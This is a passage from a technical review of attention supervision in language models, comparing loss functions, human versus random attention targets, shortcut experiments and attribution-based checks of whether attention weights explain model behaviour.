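In the example sentence "A wet dog swims home", "dog" and "swims" are marked, so each has a target of 0.5. One head gives the five words weights of 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The squared error is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01, or 0.38. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.06. The attention mass is 0.40, so 1 − mass is 0.60. The table compares this head with three others that have the same mass.

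| "A" | "wet" | "dog" | "swims" | "home" | Squared error | Divergence | 1 − mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The divergence roughly doubles when "swims" has almost no weight, and it grows without limit as that weight approaches zero. A head trained to minimize it has to spread its attention over every marked word, including redundant ones. With attention mass as the objective, the head can choose among the marked words. Squared error is lowest for the head in the last row, which ignores the marks and attends to all five words equally. Squaring penalizes one large misplaced weight more than several small ones, so this loss penalizes attention sinks especially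 heavily.

No measure has proved best in general. Stacey and colleagues got better results with squared error than with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Arib and colleagues preferred the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gave an average accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 31.7% for the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence and 32.4% for the version with target and actual attention swapped. These are small differences on one small model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically compared ways of training on marked evidence across a wider range of tasks.

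### Human explanations for language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". An annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the target words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Models often learn to guess the answer from the wording of the hypothesis alone. Stacey and colleagues hoped that human explanations would teach BERT features that carry over to other datasets.

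They trained on about 550,000 pairs from the SNLI dataset. Their loss covered only the last-layer attention of the special token whose vector BERT uses to classify the pair, whereas the diagnosis loss averaged over every position in the patient record.

| Test set | BERT | With attention supervision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard, where guessing from the hypothesis fails | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
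| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS, where simple rules about syntax fail | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI, written to be difficult for models | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

These accuracies are averages over 25 training runs. The gains are small but statistically significant, except that the HANS result is not significant after correcting for testing several datasets. The drop on ANLI was not significant. The improvement outside the training data was more notable, because earlier attempts to train on these explanations had not achieved it. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 points, from 92.59% to 92.69%.

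To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.50%, lower than that of the model trained without the attention loss. The gain therefore depended on training attention toward the right words.

They chose heads by their effect on accuracy, not by where the heads already attended, as in the diagnosis trial. They supervised each of the 12 heads in the last layer on its own, ranked the results, then tried the best 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 together. Supervising all 12 helped, but supervising the best three helped most. They argue that heads do different jobs, and that a shared target removes this variety. The changes in attention fit this account. Punctuation, which often absorbs idle attention, received 14.2% of the weight in the model trained without attention supervision. That fell to 0.9%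 with 12 supervised heads, but only to 7.7% with three.

Supervision increased attention to the premise. In the last layer, the premise and the separator after it received 22.9% of the attention weight without supervision and 50.9% when all twelve heads were supervised. In the layer below, which the loss did not cover, their share rose from 31.1% to 54.2%. Supervising only three heads raised it just as much, to 54.8%. The increased attention plausibly explains the improvement on SNLI-hard, although the researchers did not test this by blocking that attention.

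Choosing which heads to steer may also matter less than the comparison of three heads with twelve suggests. Stacey and colleagues adapted an earlier method that applies the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the average of all heads. The adapted method gained 0.22 points on SNLI, about half as much as their own method, but on MultiNLI the two gained nearly the same amount, 0.87 and 0.88 points.

### Sentiment and faithful attention

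Zhong and colleagues also tested whether supervision made attention more faithful. Their model predicted how one entity in a sentence felt about another, or whether one helped or harmed the other. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the marked word is "hurt". Without supervision, the model attended mainly to "Medicare".

The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence, with one attention layer that averages the results. Supervising its attention raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of opinions in news text, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, which covers help and harm. Using the same annotations to train the model to predict which words had been marked reached only 63.0% and 85.1%, so the extra annotations alone did not explain the benefit. About 100 marked examples were enough for attention supervision to gain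 roughly 2.5 points.

To test faithfulness, they replaced each word with a placeholder and noted which word's replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to find that word. For correct predictions on GFBF, the count fell from 8.5 words to 2.0 after training, and the attention weight on words ranked above it fell from 0.78 to 0.10. A random ranking would give a weight of about 0.5, so the untrained attention had been a worse guide to the model's behavior than chance.

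On MPQA, the supervised model still needed 17.0 checks, and the words ranked above the influential word had a total attention weight of 0.69. But in about 700 comparisons, people judged the supervised attention the better explanation 34.7% of the time and the unsupervised attention 18.0%, with the rest tied. Supervision made the model more accurate and its attention more plausible, but the attention was still unfaithful.

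Zhong and colleagues suspected that the length of the marked passages was the cause. These averaged fewer than two words on GFBF but more than four on MPQA, and included phrases such as "dissatisfaction over". The target gives "over" as much weight as "dissatisfaction", and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes a model that ignores "over". The test may also work less well on long passages. If two words convey the same sentiment, replacing either one changes little, so a different word may score as the most influential.

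### Heads that copy labels

Cho and colleagues' method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning, uses no loss on the model's output. Each prompt contains four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. At the last position, where the model answers, some heads attend mainly to the earlier labels, and the model tends to give the label that gets the most attention from these heads. Cho and colleagues call them induction heads, after the copying heads that earlier researchers found in small models.

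A head counts as an induction head for a given prompt if its total weight on label tokens exceeds k / (k + log n), where k is the number of examples and n the number of tokens. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.46 if the logarithm is natural. The loss for each such head is:

loss = A × Σ α over wrong labels + B × Σ (1 − α) over right labels

Here α is the weight from the last position. Other heads add nothing to the loss. Training updates only the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend. The factors A and B start at 0.5 and 1.0, and a controller adjusts A during training to keep the number of induction heads steady.

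Cho and colleagues tested nine models with 0.8 to 56 billion parameters on eight classification datasets, using 512 training examples per dataset. Average accuracy rose for every model. The smallest gain was 2.3 points, for s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the largest was 17.6 points, for GPT-2 XL. Llama 3 8B improved from 66.6% to 80.2%. On GPT-2 Large, the method reached 63.2%, compared with 53.8% for MetaICL, which trains the whole model on 3.55 million examples. That comparison favors the new method, because Cho and colleagues trained on the task they were testing, while MetaICL trains on a broad mix of tasks.

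Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same task is a better baseline. It was more accurate than the attention method in three of four models and matched it in the fourth. For Qwen2.5 32B, for example, it reached 82.1%, compared with 79.6% for the attention method. The attention method took less than half the time and did less damage to other tasks, but the damage was still considerable. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set fell from 75.3% to 65.0% with the attention method and to 62.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

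Since there is no output loss, the entire gain comes from the attention loss. This is better evidence that attention affects answers than the diagnosis trial, which used both losses. But the attention target is also much closer to the answer than a laboratory finding is to a diagnosis, because a head that attends to the right label and copies it has practically answered the question.

Cho and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Applying the loss to all heads instead of only the induction heads, with A and B fixed, reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 80.1% to 70.4%. Falcon3 7B lost only 1.3 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did no worse. Restricting training to induction heads was important in one of the three models. Both terms of the loss mattered more consistently. Without the reward for attending to right labels, Llama 3 8B fell to 58.8%,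 below its accuracy before training.

In another test, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B questions to sort into six types, using prompts in which no example had the correct label. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 68.7% after attention training. Copying the correct label cannot explain this gain, because the label was absent, and the induction heads put almost no weight on the labels that were present. The training also changed how the model answered in some way that these heads' attention weights do not show.

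### Copying a teacher's attention step by step

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", often including its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues observed that students sometimes repeat a number from a problem and then fail to use it, so they trained the student to copy how the teacher's attention to each number changes from one reasoning step to the next. For commonsense questions, they replaced the numbers with keywords that the teacher had named as important.

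The method treats each sentence as a step and adds up the attention weights from its tokens to each number or keyword. For example, 5 steps and 13 numbers give a table of 5 rows and 13 columns. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's rows, after a softmax turns each row into shares. Because the table's size depends only on the text, the two models can have different tokenizers and different numbers of layers. The layers are combined in a weighted average, with more weight on the teacher's layers where attention varies most between neighboring numbers.

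The trials paired Llama 3 8B as teacher with GPT-2 Large as student, and Qwen2.5 32B as teacher with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, as student. The baseline is the same training on answers and written reasoning without the attention loss. The training data came only from SVAMP (800 problems) and CommonsenseQA (9,741 problems).

| Test set | Questions | GPT-2 Large, baseline | With attention loss | TinyLlama, baseline | With attention loss |
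|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 200 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| SingleEq | 108 | 36.1 | 39.8 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| AsDiv | 406 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 19.1 | 21.0 | 28.9 | 30.3 |

Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, but some of the gains mean little. GPT-2 Large solved only three more problems on SVAMP, and its scores on CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices per question, are no better than guessing. TinyLlama's gains on SVAMP and AsDiv are much larger. However, another method, which ties the reasoning more closely to the answer and uses no attention loss, reached 64.5% on SVAMP and 42.6% on AsDiv, so nearly all of the AsDiv gain was possible without supervising attention.

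In a further test with GPT-2 Medium, the researchers tried ten pairings of one teacher layer with one student layer instead of averaging across layers. The average accuracy on SVAMP and AsDiv ranged from 30.5% to 35.8%, compared with 29.1% for the baseline and 37.5% for the full method. Every pairing beat the baseline, which could mean that useful information about the numbers is present throughout the teacher, or that almost any extra attention target helps a small model trained on 800 problems. Training on attention to randomly chosen words would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparisons do not include it.

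### What a gain in accuracy leaves undecided

In these trials, attention supervision tends to help most when the model is weak or has little training data. BERT gained 0.4 points with half a million examples, while the sentiment model gained 8.3 points on a dataset with about 700 training examples of help and harm. The weaker GPT-2 XL gained far more than s1.1. This suggests that the targets provide information about the task that a model could otherwise learn from more data. The gains don't imply that the trained model relies on the passages it now attends to.

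An attention loss can also raise accuracy through a side effect. Arib and colleagues report gains of 5.0 to 8.4 points on competition mathematics over training on output probabilities alone. The largest gain was in Qwen3-4B, which scored 46.8% before training, 42.4% after training on outputs alone and 50.8% with the attention loss added. More than half of that gain came from avoiding the drop caused by training on outputs alone. Responses grew from about 1,100 tokens to 6,100 during the output-only training but stayed below 1,600 with the attention loss. When the researchers raised the limit on response length from 16,000 tokens to 38,000, the gap shrank to 5.8 points, so some of the benefit apparently came from shorter answers that finished within the limit.

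Conversely, training can change how a model reaches its answers without making it more accurate. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, trained small models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, supervising their attention at the points where a larger teacher model chose a code. On a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned codes, Qwen3-4B scored 0.149 with this supervision and 0.143 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Storing the weights at higher numerical precision during ordinary training raised the score to 0.187.

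In another student, SmolLM3-3B, the loss had a clear internal effect. Saha Roy used a form of activation patching, copying the outputs of the 40 most important heads from a run on one patient's record into a run on another's. This restored 48% of the model's preference between similar codes after ordinary distillation and 77% after attention supervision, although the model assigned codes no more accurately with attention supervision. Its heads also attended more to the evidence that human coders had marked. Yet when Saha Roy deleted that evidence, the model's choice of code weakened no more, or only slightly more, than after ordinary distillation.

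## Comparisons with random targets

An attention loss can help a model by teaching it which words bear on the answer, or simply by making training harder, which often keeps a model from memorizing its examples. A random-target control separates these effects. It uses the same heads, loss and weighting, but trains the heads toward randomly chosen tokens instead of reasoning cues. If random tokens help as much as the cues, the content of the annotation did not cause the gain.

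The control splits the gain into two parts:

gain = (random targets − no supervision) + (human targets − random targets)

Suppose a model scores 80% without attention supervision, 83% with random targets and 84% with human ones. Three of the four points gained would have come with any target, and the annotators' choice of words added one. A trial without a random-target control, like the one in medical diagnosis, cannot show how much of its gain came from the annotators' choices.

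### Random cues in images

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports this kind of comparison for models that answer questions about pictures. In its main dataset, the common answers differ between training and test questions, so a model that guesses from the wording of a question does badly. Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to respond more strongly to the parts of a picture that people had marked as relevant. Both act on gradients rather than attention weights. Gradients measure how much a small change to part of the picture would shift the answer. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

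| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| regions people marked | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| regions people had not marked | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues then removed the cues and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Accuracy still reached 48.9%. All these methods also lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to between 70% and 78%. They concluded that the methods work by weakening the model's tendency to guess from the question.

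### Human and random words in text

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues applied the control to attention weights in text models in *BERT, are you paying attention?* (2026). They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether a comment supports or opposes a topic.

| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Average tokens | Average marked tokens |
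|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews | 1,472 | 489 | 33 |
| SST | snippets of film reviews | 6,541 | 22 | 10 |
| HateXplain | hate speech | 14,102 | 27 | 11 |
| VAST | stance on a topic | 519 | 128 | 32 |

They trained on 100, 200 and 500 examples and on each full dataset, and also tested the models on eight other datasets. They supervised the attention of the classification token in the last layer, averaged over all heads. They tried five losses: squared error, absolute error, Kullback–Leibler divergence, attention mass, and an order loss that penalizes any unmarked token that gets more weight than a marked one.

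The random target has as many tokens as the annotators marked, drawn from the unmarked tokens wherever possible. This makes it a stricter control than a draw from all tokens would be. An average SST snippet has 10 marked tokens and 12 unmarked ones, so the random target covers 10 of those 12 and is close to the opposite of the human target. If the random target helps, the reason is not that it includes some of the marked words.

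The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing gives an F1 of about .50. The table gives BERT's F1 on texts from the same dataset, averaged over the five losses.

| Dataset | Training examples | No supervision | Human targets | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
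| IMDb | 100 | .57 | .62 | .55 |
| IMDb | 200 | .48 | .66 | .64 |
| IMDb | 500 | .74 | .89 | .87 |
| IMDb | 1,472 | .92 | .93 | .91 |
| SST | 100 | .55 | .60 | .58 |
| SST | 200 | .37 | .78 | .78 |
| SST | 500 | .85 | .88 | .87 |
| SST | 6,541 | .89 | .91 | .90 |

With 500 IMDb reviews, human targets raised F1 by .15 and random targets by .13. The pattern also appeared on other datasets. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, BERT models trained on those 500 IMDb reviews scored .53 without supervision. With attention mass as the loss, they scored .78 with human targets and .77 with random ones. Human targets scored slightly higher in most rows, but results often varied by several hundredths between training runs, and the researchers averaged only three runs.

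The gains over no supervision may be exaggerated for the smallest training sets. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a good learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for every method. With 100 SST examples, they used a rate for the unsupervised model at least 200 times lower than for any of the five losses, so that model hardly trained. They appear to have used the same settings for human and random targets, so comparing those two with each other is fairer than comparing either with no supervision.

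The researchers also tried a uniform target, meant to spread attention over all tokens. It performed about as well as no supervision. This suggests that not every extra loss helps, but the uniform loss may not have worked as intended, because its published scaling factors are mostly negative, which would reverse its direction.

BERT's results on film reviews are the most reliable part of the study. Some of the other results are hard to use. BERT's published scores on HateXplain are identical to its SST scores, and the VAST test set has only 21 texts. For DeBERTa models trained on SST and tested on other reviews, human and random targets have identical scores and standard deviations under four of the five losses at every training size, which is very unlikely if the models were trained separately.

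A smaller comparison also found little difference. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) supervised the attention of BERT models that detect hate speech. On English posts, F1 was .682 with human targets and .659 with random ones. On Portuguese comments about politicians, it was .906 with human targets and .904 with random ones. They trained each model only once, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

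In natural language inference, by contrast, Stacey and colleagues' gain disappeared when they shuffled the target weights. The amount of training data may explain the difference. With over half a million examples, the model would memorize little even without a random target, so only the content of the explanations could help. In the film-review data, random targets helped most with 200 or 500 examples and made almost no difference with the full datasets.

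### Shuffled labels and the noise explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss acts as noise that slows overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. To test this, they trained BERT and DeBERTa on texts with randomly shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the texts, a model can lower its training loss only by memorizing.

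Without the attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With it, neither model had converged by the end of the run, and the curves for human and random targets looked similar. The loss therefore hinders memorization regardless of which words it favors.

This makes the noise explanation plausible but does not prove that slower memorization produced the gains on correctly labelled texts. A more direct test would replace the attention loss with an ordinary safeguard against overfitting, such as switching off random parts of the network during training, and check whether accuracy rises as much. Shrestha and colleagues ran such a test with their cue-free loss, but Herrewijnen and colleagues did not. The word "noise" also describes random targets better than human ones, because a model can learn to predict which words people mark but not which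 tokens a random draw will pick.

### Planted shortcuts

Human targets were clearly better than random ones in one experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and planted a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They changed every full stop and question mark in positive reviews to an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in negative reviews to a question mark. A model could then classify the altered reviews from punctuation alone.

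They tested the models on reviews with the same shortcut, on clean reviews, and on reviews with the shortcut reversed, so that positive ones had question marks. These are BERT's F1 scores with squared error as the attention loss:

| Training reviews with shortcut | Attention targets | Shortcut present | Clean text | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 1.00 | .89 | .07 |
| 25% | human | 1.00 | .90 | .27 |
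| 25% | random | 1.00 | .86 | .09 |
| 50% | none | 1.00 | .83 | .00 |
| 50% | human | 1.00 | .86 | .07 |
| 50% | random | 1.00 | .80 | .00 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 | .55 | .00 |
| 75% | human | 1.00 | .83 | .01 |
| 75% | random | 1.00 | .57 | .00 |

When the shortcut was in 75% of the training reviews, human targets raised F1 on clean text from .55 to .83, while random targets barely changed it. The random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so they also drew attention away from the shortcut. The gain must therefore have come from the words the annotators marked. Human targets also beat random ones with two other losses, Kullback–Leibler divergence (.82 with human targets and .62 with random ones) and absolute error (.78 and .43). The difference was small for attention mass (.64 and .59), and there was almost none for the order loss (.76 and .77).

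A likely reason is that the marks supply information the labels no longer provide. The shortcut appears in 375 of the 500 reviews, so the model can predict those labels from the shortcut alone, and only the other 125 labels train it to recognize sentiment. The unsupervised score of .55 is close to the .57 that BERT reached with 100 ordinary reviews. Human targets also train the model to pick out the sentiment words in the 375 reviews with the shortcut.

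The scores on reversed shortcuts are much worse. An F1 near zero means the model got almost every review wrong, far worse than guessing. With human targets and 75% of reviews altered, BERT judged clean reviews well but still followed the punctuation whenever it conflicted with the words. Attention supervision had taught it to read sentiment but hadn't stopped it from using the shortcut. With human targets, giving the attention loss more weight improved the scores on reversed reviews, so a stronger loss may further reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut.

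DeBERTa, the stronger model, depended less on punctuation to begin with. With the shortcut in 75% of training reviews, it scored .88 on clean text without supervision, and the absolute-error loss raised this to .94 with human targets and .93 with random ones. Human targets made a difference over random ones only on reversed reviews, where the shortcut indicated the wrong label. There, the same loss raised F1 from .05 to .37 with human targets and to .20 with random ones, although results varied widely between runs.

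### What other attribution methods show

Random-target controls compare scores, so they do not directly show which words a model relies on. Herrewijnen and colleagues examined this with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each token's contribution by hiding different combinations of tokens and recording how the prediction changes. If attention supervision made a model rely more on the marked words, SHAP should rank those words higher.

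They measured the ranking with AUC, the chance that a randomly picked marked token ranks above a randomly picked unmarked one. An AUC of .50 means the ranking is unrelated to the marks. For BERT trained on all of SST with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, human targets raised the AUC of attention from .49 to .83. The AUC of SHAP was .64 without supervision and .61 with either human or random targets. Human targets therefore moved attention to the marked words without increasing those words' estimated contribution.

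SHAP values moved closer to the words people marked in some models, but random targets had about the same effect. In DeBERTa trained on HateXplain with attention mass, SHAP's AUC rose from .57 to .75 with human targets and .74 with random ones, and F1 rose from .68 to .73 with both. More accurate models tended to rely more on the words people mark, regardless of where training had directed their attention.

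Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, had already made a more thorough check with several attribution methods. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa on SST, running each setup 15 times. Besides last-layer attention, they used attention rollout, one of Abnar and Zuidema's ways of combining weights across layers, and input × gradient, which multiplies each token's input values by their effect on the output. They also used ALTI, which traces each token's contribution through the attention blocks, and DecompX, which traces it through the feed-forward blocks as well. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the human marks, as AUC multiplied by 100.

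| Attribution method | No supervision | Last-layer attention supervised | Rollout supervised, loss kept low |
|---|---|---|---|
| last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Supervising last-layer attention more than doubled its match with the marks. ALTI's match rose a little, and the other methods' matches hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues also found that attention improved only in the top layer. Because information mixes across layers, the top layer can attend to marked positions while earlier layers still collect information from unmarked words.

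The last column comes from stricter training. The researchers supervised rollout, which involves every layer, and required the attention loss to stay close to the lowest value they could reach. With this training, every method shifted toward the marked words, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on reviews from other sources. Applying the same strict limit to last-layer attention left DecompX at 56.8.

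These results challenge the usual explanation for why attention supervision helps, which is that the model relies more on the right evidence. Ordinary supervision of last-layer attention raised average F1 on one set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, with little sign that the model relied more on marked words. Most of that improvement came from fewer bad training runs, which fits the noise explanation. The models that did rely more on marked words were less accurate.

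The results also matter for methods that present supervised attention as an explanation. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, treats the tokens with the most attention as the model's reason for its decision. Training attention to match the tokens people marked makes such explanations more plausible, but Ferreira and colleagues' results show that it can do so without changing what the model relies on.

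One reply is that SHAP and similar methods may be too crude to detect subtle changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this possibility, and their shortcut experiment gives it some support. With 75% of reviews altered, training with squared error and human targets raised BERT's F1 on clean text by .28, but SHAP's AUC rose only from .54 to .55. If the SHAP values came from reviews with planted punctuation, however, they should not have changed, because BERT still followed the punctuation there. The reply is less convincing against Ferreira and colleagues, whose methods all detected a change when training forced one through the whole model.

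### Sufficient marks and decoder models

If attention supervision works through the content of the marks, better marks should help more. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tests this using sufficiency, the difference between a model's confidence in the right label when it sees the whole text and when it sees only the marked words. If confidence is .90 with the whole text and .85 with only the marked words, the score is .05. A score near zero means the marked words are enough on their own.

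The study covers 14 versions of tasks such as classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing arguments. It tests two models that process text in both directions, BERT and ModernBERT, and two small decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo. The decoders process text from left to right, as large generative models do, but here they only classified it. The researchers supervised attention in the last layer and trained each model three times.

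| Model | Parameters | Tasks with a higher average score | Tasks with a consistent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 6 of 14 | 0 |

A gain counts as consistent here if its whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, though intervals based on three runs are rough. The same marks could help one model and not another. When models had to recognize arguments on unfamiliar topics, attention supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14%, from .69 to about .79, but lowered the average scores of the other three models by 3% to 7%. The researchers had expected smaller benefits in decoders, because a decoder token cannot attend to marked words that come after it.

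Sufficiency did not predict where supervision would help. For BERT, tasks whose marked words were more sufficient tended to gain more. The correlation between score and gain was −0.49, since lower scores mean greater sufficiency, but with only six independent tasks this could easily be chance (P = 0.33). The other models showed little or no relation.

For individual texts, models often did better when the sufficiency score was high, meaning that the unmarked words added a lot. This is partly due to how the score is defined. A score above .50 requires the model to give the right label a probability above .50 when it sees the whole text, and with two labels that means it answers correctly. Sufficiency is therefore a poor guide to which marks are worth training on.

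The lack of a clear relation fits the noise explanation, under which the quality of the marks matters little. But this is weak support, because sufficiency may be a poor measure of quality. Cutting a text down to its marked words often leaves an ungrammatical fragment, unlike the text the model was trained on. The study also has no random-target control, so its gains could come from the marks or from the extra loss.

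### Faults in the annotations

Human targets may also fail to beat random ones because the marks are poor. People often disagree about which words matter. Muscato and colleagues report agreement of .49 on the marked words in HateXplain and .62 in the Portuguese comments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* combines the HateXplain annotations in two ways, keeping either every word that any annotator marked or only the words that all of them marked. The broader version raised ModernBERT's F1 by 22%, compared with 14% for the stricter one, and Pythia's by 7%, compared with 3%. Requiring all annotators to agree can evidently leave out words that are useful in training.

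Marks can also include words or objects that don't matter. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that this hides the benefit of cues in questions about pictures. In one dataset, matching cues to objects by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked by location were irrelevant. If half of a human target is wrong, comparing it with random targets will understate how much accurate marks could help.

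Bad marks cannot explain all of the results, though. The IMDb marks were good enough to raise BERT's F1 from .55 to .83 when the labels had become uninformative. Without planted shortcuts, marks of the same kind did little better than random targets. It seems more likely that BERT had already learned from the ordinary labels most of what the marks contained.

Even accurate annotations may mark words a model does not need. A review that calls a film "lame-brained" and "second-rate" gives its verdict twice, so a model can classify it correctly using only one of these phrases.

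A model can learn to attend to the marked words without being trained on the marked passages. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), a study of clinical reports, adding ordinary reports to the training data increased the overlap between word-level attention and human marks about as much as adding the marked passages did. The marked passages worked better for attention to whole phrases. Where ordinary reports are cheap, collecting more of them is a natural alternative to paying doctors to mark evidence.

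### Which limits carry over to large generative models

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that most of their texts were short and had many marked words, which leaves less room for attention supervision to help. Patient records and written reasoning are longer and have sparser cues. The IMDb reviews are the most similar to them, averaging 489 tokens with about 7% of tokens marked. Random targets still produced most of the gain on these reviews with 200 and 500 examples, so short texts alone do not explain why random targets did well.

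Model size is a more serious limit, because the models in the diagnosis trial are over 40 times as large as Pythia, the largest model in the sufficiency study. Larger models that have already learned a task well may gain less from a random target, just as DeBERTa gained less than BERT. But the diagnosis models trained on only about 1,700 records at a time, few enough for a large model to memorize, so the noise explanation could apply to them too, even though LoRA restricts how much training can change them.

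The finding that attention can change without changing what the model relies on probably applies to the diagnosis trial too, and may be even more relevant there. Ferreira and colleagues supervised a whole layer, while the trial supervised only four heads, so all the other heads could still collect information from anywhere in the record. A generative model also produces its answer over many steps, and the attention weights at one step are weak evidence about the other steps.

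Errors in the annotations carry over fully, and machine annotators add their own. Checking the result is also harder in large models. Ferreira and colleagues could not run ALTI or DecompX on film reviews averaging 786 tokens, because the methods took too long or ran out of memory on a single graphics processor. Many patient records are at least that long. A random-target control avoids this problem. It needs a second training run with the marks moved to random places in the same records, but no new annotation.

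## Tests of attention weight as an explanation

Ferreira and colleagues found that attention often disagreed with other attribution methods. Researchers had already begun to argue in 2019 about what such a disagreement proves. They mostly studied small classifiers similar to Zhong and colleagues' sentiment model, with a recurrent encoder such as an LSTM and a single attention layer. The attention layer averages the encoder's vectors and passes the result straight to the output layer. If attention weights explain anything, they should do so in these models, because no layers in between can change the average.

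### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half.

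| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradients | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | No context, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film review snippets | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
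| questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

The ranges cover the two classes in each classification task. In the recurrent models, attention weights agreed weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, which agreed better with each other.

The last column is for models without a recurrent encoder, in which each vector contains information only about its own word. The much higher agreement suggests that mixing information between positions causes a large part of the problem. But some of this agreement results from how Jain and Wallace calculated gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so without context, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its vector.

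The comparison is valid only if gradients and leave-one-out scores are good enough to judge attention by. Jain and Wallace say that neither is ground truth, and *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that a low correlation between importance rankings is uninformative. Kendall's τ also counts all pairs of words equally. The discharge summaries average about 1,900 tokens, so most pairs consist of two words that barely matter. Two methods could pick out the same five decisive words and still have a low τ.

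### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also looked for other attention weights that would produce the same output. One model classified a film review containing "what a waste of time" as negative with near certainty, with its attention mainly on "waste". They found a very different set of weights, mainly on "was", that gave the same output.

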